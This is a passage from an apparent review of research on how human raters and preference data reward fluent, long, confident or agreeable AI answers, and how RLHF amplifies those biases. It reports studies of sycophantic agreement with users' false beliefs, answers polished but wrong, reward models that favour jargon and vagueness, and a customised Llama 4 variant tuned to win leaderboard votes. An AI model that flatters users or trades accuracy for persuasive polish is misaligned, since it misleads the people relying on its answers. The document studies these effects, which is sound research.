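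These differences affected claims about what machines could do. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on judgements by bilingual crowdworkers, that a system translated Chinese news as well as people did. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), crowdworkers also supplied about two thirds of the judgements in a major 2019 translation competition, and fewer than half of those came from workers who had passed quality control.

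Expert raters can also be wrong. Freitag and colleagues treat detailed error marking by professionals as their best measure, but it is still human judgement. Their main result is more credible because two pools of professionals with no members in common agreed on it.

### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested whether tools and some time are enough for competent people to judge answers accurately. The 12 participants had programming experience, and most were students. Each had 20 minutes to assess pairs of answers to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. In each pair, one answer was by a person and the other by the free version of ChatGPT. Participants could search the web and run the code, but they could not look up the original question or ask ChatGPT. They typically finished about five pairs, spending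 around four minutes on each.

The researchers had already checked the ChatGPT answers against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources. The 12 participants failed to spot 39% of the incorrect answers. Seven said the logical, thorough and readable explanations had misled them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relationship between missing an error and familiarity with the topic, but with so few participants they could have detected only a strong one.

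Despite these misses, participants preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 out of 5, so they took into account at least some of the errors they found. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. A person who ignored correctness altogether would have produced a similar figure, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, or 63%.

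The study offers little support for the idea that raters hold a machine to a lower standard. The names were hidden, but participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's 81% of the time, and they preferred people's answers despite any allowances they may have made for a machine. The answers also differed in tone, length and content, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these made the wrong ones convincing. Participants' own explanations offer some evidence, but people don't always know why they believed something.

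### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept the model's answer the same and changed the explanation around it. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

In the main comparison, each answer was shown in nine versions, in which the model said that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Participants trusted an answer less when the model said that it was unsure, and more when the explanation was longer, although the answer was the same.

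Long explanations did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a participant gave more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. This chance was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare answer with a statement of confidence. The data favoured no real difference between the two.

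Every model produced answers of every length on request, so length contained no information about whether an answer was right. Readers might still reasonably expect an answer with reasons to be better supported than one without. The models' internal probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers much better, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

Participants could do little to check the model's answers. The researchers told those who saw trivia questions not to look up the answers. Those who saw multiple-choice questions had to choose an answer themselves, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. This lack of knowledge explains why participants could not detect errors, but not why they preferred longer explanations.

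Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy. However, the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had little confidence, so the models were wrong far more often than usual, about half the time on the multiple-choice questions. A participant who relied on everyday experience of chatbots would have expected too much in this experiment, even if those expectations were reasonable for ordinary use. The effect of length doesn't depend on how hard the questions were, because different people saw the same question with different explanations.

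### What the experiments held fixed

The studies differ so much in design that their error rates cannot be compared directly.

| Study | What varied | Were the claims the same? | Who decided what was right | Chance to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertiveness, complexity | No, the models wrote new responses | The researchers | Web search, but little time |
| Wu and Aji | Planted errors, grammar, spelling, length | Only roughly | The researchers, who planned and edited the errors | Experts had about two minutes per pair |
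| Martindale and Carpuat | Fluency and accuracy of one passage | Same source text, different translations | A human translation and annotators | Readers saw the human translation |
| Freitag and colleagues | Translator and type of rater | Same source texts, different translations | Professional translators | Raters saw the source text and the rest of the document |
| Kabir and colleagues | Human or ChatGPT answer | No | The researchers, using documentation and accepted answers | Web search and running code, 20 minutes in all |
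| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence of the explanation | Same answer, different reasons | Answer keys, and human scoring for trivia | Looking up trivia answers forbidden |

None of these experiments showed raters the same answer labelled as a human's and as a machine's, so they cannot separate over-attribution from reliance on fluency. They provide better evidence about the lowered standard, because raters asked directly about accuracy often judged wrong answers to be correct.

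Using a language model to rewrite claims may change them, even in an experiment that seems to hold them fixed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku, to paraphrase or rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports. When the models paraphrased single scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in how certain they sounded. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for increased empty space behind the breastbone, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the definite explanation.

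A model asked only to improve the style of an answer could easily change "this may be lung disease" to "this is lung disease", which is a different claim. Assertiveness is therefore partly a matter of content, and an experimenter who varies it has to check whether the facts have changed too. Asking human readers does not easily settle this. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to compare certainty and validated it against 129 people, but those people agreed only weakly with one another about which of two texts was more certain (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

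Fluency is even harder to vary at the level of current models. Wu and Aji added mistakes to good English, and Martindale and Carpuat used a translation so clumsy that many people misread it. Both experiments show that people object to bad writing, but not how much extra credit a rater gives to very good prose over merely competent prose with the same claims. Even in 2023, raters found bad grammar or spelling in only about 1% of the responses that Hosking and colleagues collected, so two responses from a modern assistant will rarely differ in the way these experiments tested.

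## What large sets of collected preferences show

The experiments that checked raters against the facts were small, and most used models from 2023 or earlier. Large collections of preferences contain hundreds of thousands of choices, some of them between much newer models, but they rarely record which answer was correct. Researchers can use them to find out what kinds of answer tend to win, but it is much harder to tell from votes alone whether the voters made a mistake. Longer, more cheerful and more confident answers tend to win. Answers that agree with the user have a small advantage in some collections and almost none in another. Preferred answers also sound slightly less like a person talking, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a modern ELIZA effect.

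### Who chooses, and between what

Four public collections illustrate how differently developers and researchers gather choices.

| Collection | Who chooses | What they choose between |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Crowdworkers, who imagine that they wrote the requests | Two replies, of which they pick the more helpful |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors who type their own prompts | Responses from two unnamed models, with the options "tie" and "both bad" |
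| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Four responses, in a project designed to study diverse values |
| compar:IA | Unpaid visitors, mostly French-speaking | Conversations with two unnamed models, with optional reactions to single messages |

A tenant who asks a question on Chatbot Arena may have a real lease and a broken boiler. A crowdworker who only imagines having written that question has neither, and so has less to check the answer against and less reason to care about it. But the tenant may have asked because they couldn't understand the lease, in which case it would be less help in checking the answer.

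Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, suggest that the setting also affects what people think they are judging. A Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick a favourite, while an annotator for Community Alignment may think more about values. They offer this as a possible reason for differences between the datasets but did not test it.

The effect of a rater bias also depends on which responses are paired. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually compare two different models, whose answers can differ greatly in length and layout. If a dataset mostly pairs similar responses, even a strong preference for headings will rarely determine which one a rater chooses.

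Termignon and colleagues had collected more than 250,000 votes on the voting site compar:IA by February 2026. Visitors get no payment, ranking or badge, so they have no financial reason to rush, but they also get no reward for checking the answers. Schools and universities use the site widely, and some votes presumably come from classroom exercises. On Scale AI's voting site, Showdown, comparisons appear inside an ordinary chat. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the interface then encourages the user to switch to the winning model, which gives the voter a practical reason to choose well.

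Researchers can rarely track individual voters for long. compar:IA requires no account, and the 2025 Chatbot Arena data identify users only within a session. This makes it hard to distinguish a few careful voters among many careless ones from a crowd in which everyone is moderately careful, since both can produce the same totals.

### Giving length its own score

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength, β, that makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group behind the site, adds terms for style:

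P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_left − β_right + γ × z)))

Here z is the difference in some feature, such as length, and γ is the weight that the votes give to it. The full version has four such terms, for length and for the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. LMSYS calculates each difference relative to the total:

(length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression then rescales the differences so that the weights are comparable.

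The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. The length weight depends on how votes change when the same model writes more or less than usual compared with its opponents. A model that is always long-winded and always popular doesn't show that length wins votes, because its estimated strength, β, could account for its popularity.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and two colleagues repeated the analysis and added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features.

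| Feature | August 2024 | August 2024, leaving out length | April 2025, adding emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

If the rescaling divides each difference by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same, which is equivalent to a lead of roughly 43 Elo points. An answer with the same advantage in lists, headers or bold text wins less than 51% of the time.

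The third column leaves length out of the regression. Lists then appear to matter more than three times as much, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. A quality that nobody measured, such as correctness, can distort a feature's apparent effect in the same way.

Small weights can still change the order of a leaderboard when models have similar scores. In August 2024, five models shared sixth place. After LMSYS controlled for length and formatting, they ranked between fourth and eighteenth.

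| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank after controlling for style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. In a separate ranking for hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

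The length weight had barely changed by April 2025, although answers had become much longer. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft that analyses 241,768 Chatbot Arena comparisons, found that the average response grew from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 between April and July 2025. Pieces of bold text per response rose from 6 to 18. The votes fit better with people leaning towards the longer of two answers than with people wanting a certain length. If they wanted a certain length, the advantage of extra words should have shrunk as answers approached it.

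### Sixteen characters

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that the chosen responses in HH-RLHF averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. They call the bias toward longer responses consistent but modest, and note that most pairs differ very little in length.

A small average difference does not necessarily mean that raters were indifferent to length. If they choose the longer response with probability p, and the two typically differ by d characters, the chosen response will be longer by an average of

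(2p − 1) × d

The average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses doesn't show how often raters choose the longer one. In a hypothetical dataset where the two responses in each pair differ by 80 characters and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time, chosen responses are 16 characters longer on average. The average is the same if the responses differ by 400 characters and raters choose the longer one 52% of the time. A preference for longer answers in some conversations could also cancel out a preference for shorter ones in others.

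The averages may also understate the relative difference in length. The examples that Oprea and Bâra print contain whole conversations, which are identical within a pair until the last reply. If the averages cover whole conversations, the difference is still 16 characters, but that is a larger share of the replies that raters were comparing. When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model length as a separate input, its accuracy in identifying the chosen response rose from 72% to 75%. Measures of toxicity and of relevance to the prompt each helped more.

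### Cheerfulness and doubt

Chen and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Unexpectedly, very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite answer would not give users what they asked for.

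These percentages do not control for which model wrote the answer. In the regression, which does, a very positive tone has a weight of only 0.029, compared with −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Much of the raw advantage of a very positive tone therefore probably came from the models that used it, or from other features of their answers. The weight for emojis is almost zero (−0.004), although *From Lists to Emojis* counts them among the format patterns that models can exploit to rise on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena's.

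Caoui found that voters preferred positive responses to neutral ones, and describes their dislike of negative and tentative responses as strong. This wording suggests that voters dislike tentativeness more than they like a positive tone. A language model classified each response as assertive ("You should do X"), neutral or tentative ("This might help" or "I don't know"). Caoui then estimated how each feature affected votes, allowing people's tastes to vary with the prompt.

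Hosking and colleagues' raters also gave their lowest scores to responses written to sound unsure, although these contained the fewest factual errors. If the same were true on Chatbot Arena, voters would often reject the more accurate answer. For example, they might reject "The lease is ambiguous, but the landlord probably has to pay" in favour of "The tenant is responsible."

But Caoui did not check whether the tentative answers were right, and there are good reasons to vote against some of them. "I don't know" is little use to a tenant if the other answer quotes the relevant lease clause. A model may also hedge more on questions it answers badly, in which case hedging is a reasonable sign of a worse answer. Between Caoui's two samples, the share of assertive responses rose from 42% to 48%, while the share of tentative ones fell from 16% to 14%.

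### Voters who prefer less of a person

If people gave a model more credit for seeming human, human-sounding responses ought to do well. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the reverse in most settings. They measured human-like tone by asking how probable a response would be after "He said" or "She said", compared with after "It said". GPT-2 supplied the probabilities:

score = log [P("He said" or "She said", then the text) / P("It said", then the text)]

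"Hello!" gets a positive score because it comes from people more often than from things, while computer code gets a negative one. Four students who knew the project labelled samples of text, and their labels broadly agreed with the scores.

In PRISM, a set of choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries, the preferred responses were about 4% less human-like. They were about 1% less human-like in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and two other datasets showed differences in the same direction. Greetings were the exception in PRISM, where the preferred responses to them were 3% more human-like, although this difference was not statistically significant.

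Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and showed people its answers beside the original model's, using examples where the tone clearly differed. People preferred the new model for 40% of the 500 prompts and the original for 36%, but the difference was not significant. Some who chose the less human answers found them less wordy. Others disliked a machine pretending to have feelings, and one objected to an AI "implying that it's sorry". People who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging.

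These results count against a simple ELIZA account and fit poorly with the theory that raters treat the model as a person and reward it for good manners. However, the differences are small, and the measure covers only the first 300 characters of a response, where a model often writes "No problem, I can help you with that!" A voter may resent having to wait for the answer without having any view on whether the machine should seem human.

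The result fits better with the idea that raters infer knowledge from how an answer is written. The less human-like responses also sounded higher in status, more like someone commanding than someone pleading (the correlation between human-like tone and status was −0.80). Raters who prefer an impersonal tone could still give too much credit to text that sounds like a reference book.

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred less human-like text, while Chen and colleagues found that they preferred cheerful text. These findings are compatible because warmth and human-like tone are only moderately correlated (0.45), so an answer can be upbeat and impersonal. The datasets also cover different periods and models.

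### When agreeing with the user is right

Many people suspect that raters taught models to be sycophantic by choosing responses that agreed with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta cite Sharma and colleagues (2024) for the claim that preference data may reward validation. They also cite 2026 work by Cheng and colleagues (not *HUMT DUMT*), which found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones in four datasets.

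Agreement with a user is often correct, so counting it is not enough to test this suspicion. For example, a good answer will agree with a tenant who correctly says that the lease makes the landlord responsible for the boiler. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated valid claims from invalid and disputed ones. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to assess the user's claims and rate each response on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the claim.

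The study, dated October 2026, covers 41,783 interactions that contained at least one claim. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The difference, 10.6 percentage points, is the agreeability gap. The table shows the overall gaps and some of the gaps for particular kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
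|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes from ties. If we leave out ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both. In Community Alignment, they did so only 52% of the time. (Each choice among four responses there counts as three pairs, so the large number of pairs overstates how much independent evidence there is.)

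Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. They think this undermines the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit this conclusion quite well. Chatbot Arena fits it less well, because its largest gap in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. For example, if a user insists that they were right to read a partner's messages, Chatbot Arena voters seem to favour the response that takes the user's side.

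That figure of 23.4 may be imprecise. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples, and a category with barely more than 100 would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. On a separate yes-or-no measure, preferred responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely to agree inappropriately.

The grader's accuracy is also uncertain. Its verdicts matched people's on 92% of 299 examples and 93% of a further 99, and two other models gave overall gaps in the same direction. But the second of these checks used yes-or-no judgements, whereas the gaps depend on a seven-step scale. The grader also has to judge whether the user's claim is true in order to decide whether agreement was appropriate. It may share weaknesses with the people whose choices it is analysing, such as accepting confident claims too readily.

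The gaps are also simple comparisons, not adjusted for length or other features of style. A response that explains why the user is right may win because it is longer or because it is correct. In a dataset with many valid user claims, raters could therefore prefer agreement for good reasons, and a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to favour agreement in general.

### Llama 4 Maverick

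When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the score of "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. Meta gave the score as "ELO of 1417" in its announcement, as reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison. That version was different from the Maverick that developers could download.

LMArena responded to questions about this by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what it expected from companies. LMArena changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the site.

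The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers from Meta's customised experimental version as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. That version fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and sentiment. Neowin reported that the unmodified version, once it had its own votes, ranked below rivals that were already months old.

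According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it had used a chat-optimized version and that it experimented with many variants. heise online also notes that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that the label included the word "Experimental". However, the label carried no warning that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

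The episode is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation that a developer can win votes by tuning a model for them, but it is weaker evidence that voters were fooled. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and people who wanted a lively conversation may have got a better one from the experimental version. Someone would have to check the facts in those 2,000 comparisons to find out whether it also won with wrong answers.

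### Bias, taste or a better answer

The earlier formula, u = a × correctness + b × polish, helps to explain why more votes alone would not settle the matter. Suppose that polish here means length, and that a regression on votes includes length but not correctness. Let r be how much the average advantage in correctness increases with each unit of extra length. The regression then reports a length weight of roughly

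b + a × r

Very different voters can therefore produce the same weight of about 0.25, close to the one that Chatbot Arena reported. (These values of a, b and r are invented.)

| Voters and answers | a | b | r | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters like length, which has no connection with correctness | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Voters don't care about length, but longer answers are more often right | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
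| Voters like length a lot, and longer answers are more often wrong | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which may make the answer both longer and better. Estimating a separate strength for each model doesn't help, because the same model can reason at length about one question and not another. Caoui similarly warns that the effect of length in his estimates partly reflects completeness and accuracy. A style-controlled ranking may therefore correct for a bias towards long answers, but it may also remove credit that a model earned by explaining things properly.

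Even a perfect estimate of b would not distinguish bias from taste. Someone who asks for a concise Python script wants a short answer, but someone planning a trip to Paris in detail probably wants headings and lists. Caoui found that formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language won votes for mathematics and code but usually lost them for practical advice. This looks more like people choosing what suits the task than a general weakness for impressive writing, which should have favoured complex language in every category.

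The votes also show that people respond to more than presentation. In Caoui's analysis, models that score well on knowledge tests did better with voters on every kind of prompt. But this result concerns a model's average ability, so voters could reliably favour knowledgeable models and still accept most of those models' confident mistakes.

Chatbot Arena voters can mark both responses as bad. Lenient voters should do this less often, so the share of "both bad" votes should give some evidence about lowered standards. In English-language comparisons, that share fell from 18.8% in the summer of 2024 to 11.4% in the spring and summer of 2025. Excluding ties, the ratio of votes for either model to votes against both rose from 3.3 to 6.4. Caoui models each voter as having a threshold that a response must reach, which might be the quality they expect from a search engine. In this kind of model,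 adding c to the value of both responses multiplies the ratio by e^c, so the rise is equivalent to a c of ln(6.4 / 3.3), or about 0.65.

Better answers would have produced that increase, but so would voters lowering their standards by the same amount. Mathematics also fell from 11% to 4% of the prompts. If voters find it easier to spot wrong mathematical answers than poor advice, this change alone would have led them to press the button less often, even if the models had not improved and voters had kept the same standards.

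## What training does with raters' errors

Training a model on raters' votes can turn a slight bias in the votes into a strong one in the model's answers. The harm depends on how well raters check answers and on whether the model's polished answers already tend to be the wrong ones. In the best-known experiment on this, training made wrong answers more convincing to human readers. A later team found that the experiment had withheld most of the information the model needed to answer correctly, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first seemed.

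### How a mild taste becomes a strong habit

Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses but also penalises the assistant for drifting away from the starting model. If training balances the two perfectly, the trained model follows an exact formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / τ)

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward / τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A large τ keeps the model close to its starting point, while a small τ makes the new probabilities depend mostly on the reward.

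Suppose the reward model has learned the raters' values exactly, as a × correctness + b × polish, with b = 0.6. Between two answers that differ only in polish, these raters pick the polished one 65% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. With τ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a polished answer by exp(0.6 / 0.2), or about 20. Dividing by τ multiplies b by five, so training in effect applies the raters' mild preference five times.

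The table gives invented starting shares for a model's many answers to the boiler question. Most of the correct answers are plain, and nearly half of the wrong ones are polished.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training, raters hardly check (a = 0.1, b = 0.6) | After training, raters check (a = 1.0, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 40% | 8.6% | 27.8% |
| Correct, polished | 5% | 21.7% | 69.7% |
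| Wrong, plain | 30% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, polished | 25% | 65.8% | 2.3% |
| All correct answers | 45% | 30.3% | 97.5% |

Both groups of raters like polish equally, and training on either group's judgements produces a model whose answers are polished most of the time. But the model's accuracy falls by a third when it is trained on judgements from the raters who hardly check, whereas training on the other group's judgements makes it almost always right.

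Poor checking alone would not cause the fall. Suppose the model still starts at 45% correct and 30% polished, but correct answers are more likely to be polished: 25% of its answers are correct and polished, 20% correct and plain, 5% wrong and polished, and 50% wrong and plain. Training on the judgements of the raters who hardly check would then raise accuracy to 85%. If polish had no connection with correctness, accuracy would still rise to 57%, because these raters slightly prefer correct answers and their preference for polish would not favour wrong ones.

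Stronger optimisation does not always lower accuracy. With the shares in the table and the raters who hardly check, accuracy is 42% at τ = 1 and 30% at τ = 0.2, but it rises to 60% at τ = 0.05. Answers that are both correct and polished get the highest reward, so very strong optimisation eventually favours them. A developer shouldn't count on this recovery, because it requires a reward model that reliably registers a small difference in correctness. If the raters gave correctness no weight, accuracy would keep falling towards 17%, the share of correct answers among the polished ones.

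### The covariance condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about when training increases a behaviour. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(reward / τ) among the starting model's responses, meaning that the two tend to be high together. When training pushes only gently, the condition is simpler:

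change in the behaviour ≈ covariance of the behaviour with the reward / τ

For accuracy in the boiler example, the covariance is

a × 0.2475 − b × 0.085

The first number is the variance of correctness (0.45 × 0.55). The second measures how strongly polish goes with error. It is the 13.5% of answers that would be both correct and polished if the two were unrelated, minus the 5% that actually are. The covariance is −0.026 for the raters who hardly check, so accuracy falls, and +0.197 for those who check, so accuracy rises. With this model and this preference for polish, gentle training helps only when a is above about 0.21.

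Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define narrowly as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their formula implies that if a model almost never does this, training has little to amplify, whatever the reward. They also trace the reward back to the votes, showing that only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can make it favour agreement. Whether it does depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that the agreeing response wins.

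The average log-odds can disagree with a simple count of votes. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine correcting answers 60% of the time each, but beats a tenth, which is superb, only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so the learned reward leans slightly towards correction. Researchers have counted how often the agreeable response won in the large preference datasets, but these counts are therefore only a rough guide to what a reward model will learn.

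Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and correction scored higher on most of them.

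The researchers then optimised for the reward using a simpler method than full training, sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. This supports the predicted direction, though not the exact formula, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

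Sampling also can't show where the reward models' bias came from. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. A tenant who already believes that tenants pay for boilers will find the wrong answer familiar and reassuring, but a rater who gets the question from someone else may not. The researchers call this a conjecture and did not test it.

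### Polish is easy to copy

The harmful case in the table requires a model whose polish is not a reliable sign of its knowledge. The two usually develop together in human writers, but developers can give a model one without the other.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate ChatGPT using examples of its output. Human evaluators rated these imitators well, which the researchers attribute to their fluent, confident and well-structured style. The imitators' answers were much less factually accurate than ChatGPT's, and one matched ChatGPT's style while being completely wrong. Training the models to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of topics did not improve their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered them. Training on imitation examples made specifically for that test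 closed much of the gap with ChatGPT.

This result shows that a model can learn to sound like a knowledgeable assistant far more easily than it can acquire the knowledge, and that human raters may not notice the difference. It is not a case of RLHF amplifying a bias, because no reward model was involved. The models date from 2023, and a current model that imitates a better one may well start with better factual knowledge.

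Newer evidence shows how much training narrows a model's style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from the original models and 98.5% of those from the assistants. Models wrote both sets, so machine authorship alone can't explain the difference.

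The assistants' recognisable style might come from raters' choices, or equally from the model responses and written examples that developers use in the same training stages. Anand and colleagues did not separate these sources. A detectable style is also not necessarily one that raters liked, and in the vote data people slightly preferred answers that sounded less human.

### Reward models that exaggerate

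Even a reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly can lead to long-winded answers. If the lengths of a model's responses follow a bell curve, and the reward rises by 0.25 for each standard deviation of extra length, training at τ = 0.2 raises the average length by 0.25 / 0.2, or 1.25 standard deviations. A response of average length is then longer than about 89% of the responses from before training.

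According to Wen and colleagues' summary of *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained a model against a reward model learned from users' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the model began to write lengthy responses of lower quality. Wen and colleagues consider this failure fairly benign because a person can see that the answers have become long and poor.

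A reward model may also favour a feature more than the raters did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, cancels out changes that come from rewriting itself. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority view.

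Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1%. People mostly agreed with them about structure, so in that case the models were reproducing a human preference. They erred most often on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs.

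Across all the features, having more of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36). For example, a vague answer to a technical question might list five benefits in general terms, where a good answer would explain one benefit properly. People tended to choose the better answer when they saw the two side by side, but the reward models often did not.

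Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 training examples. When only one response used lists or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They propose that reward models magnify small regularities like these.

A reward model may learn to favour technical vocabulary even when raters don't. Suppose that raters chose a technical answer because it was accurate. If the reward model can't detect accuracy, it will rely on the next best predictor of their choice, the technical vocabulary, just as a regression that omits correctness attributes its effect to correlated variables. Later answers that have the vocabulary without the accuracy will then score well. Hiring more careful raters would not solve this problem, because the original raters made no mistake.

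The experiment doesn't establish this explanation. The people who judged the rewritten pairs did not make the choices recorded in the Skywork data, which combines several datasets. A single exaggerated feature may also be easier to notice in a rewritten pair than in ordinary answers. Finally, majority votes of three people are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with some of them.

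Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried a remedy. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and continued training the reward model on the edited pairs with the original choice unchanged. This gave the model examples in which the jargon-filled answer was rejected. They mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena comparisons to keep the data realistic.

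| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |
| Average | −6.9 |

The average fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The two increases show a risk of the method. Before the extra training, the reward models had favoured structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so training them against these features moved them away from human preferences. The researchers did not train an assistant with the retrained reward models, so it isn't known whether its answers would have improved.

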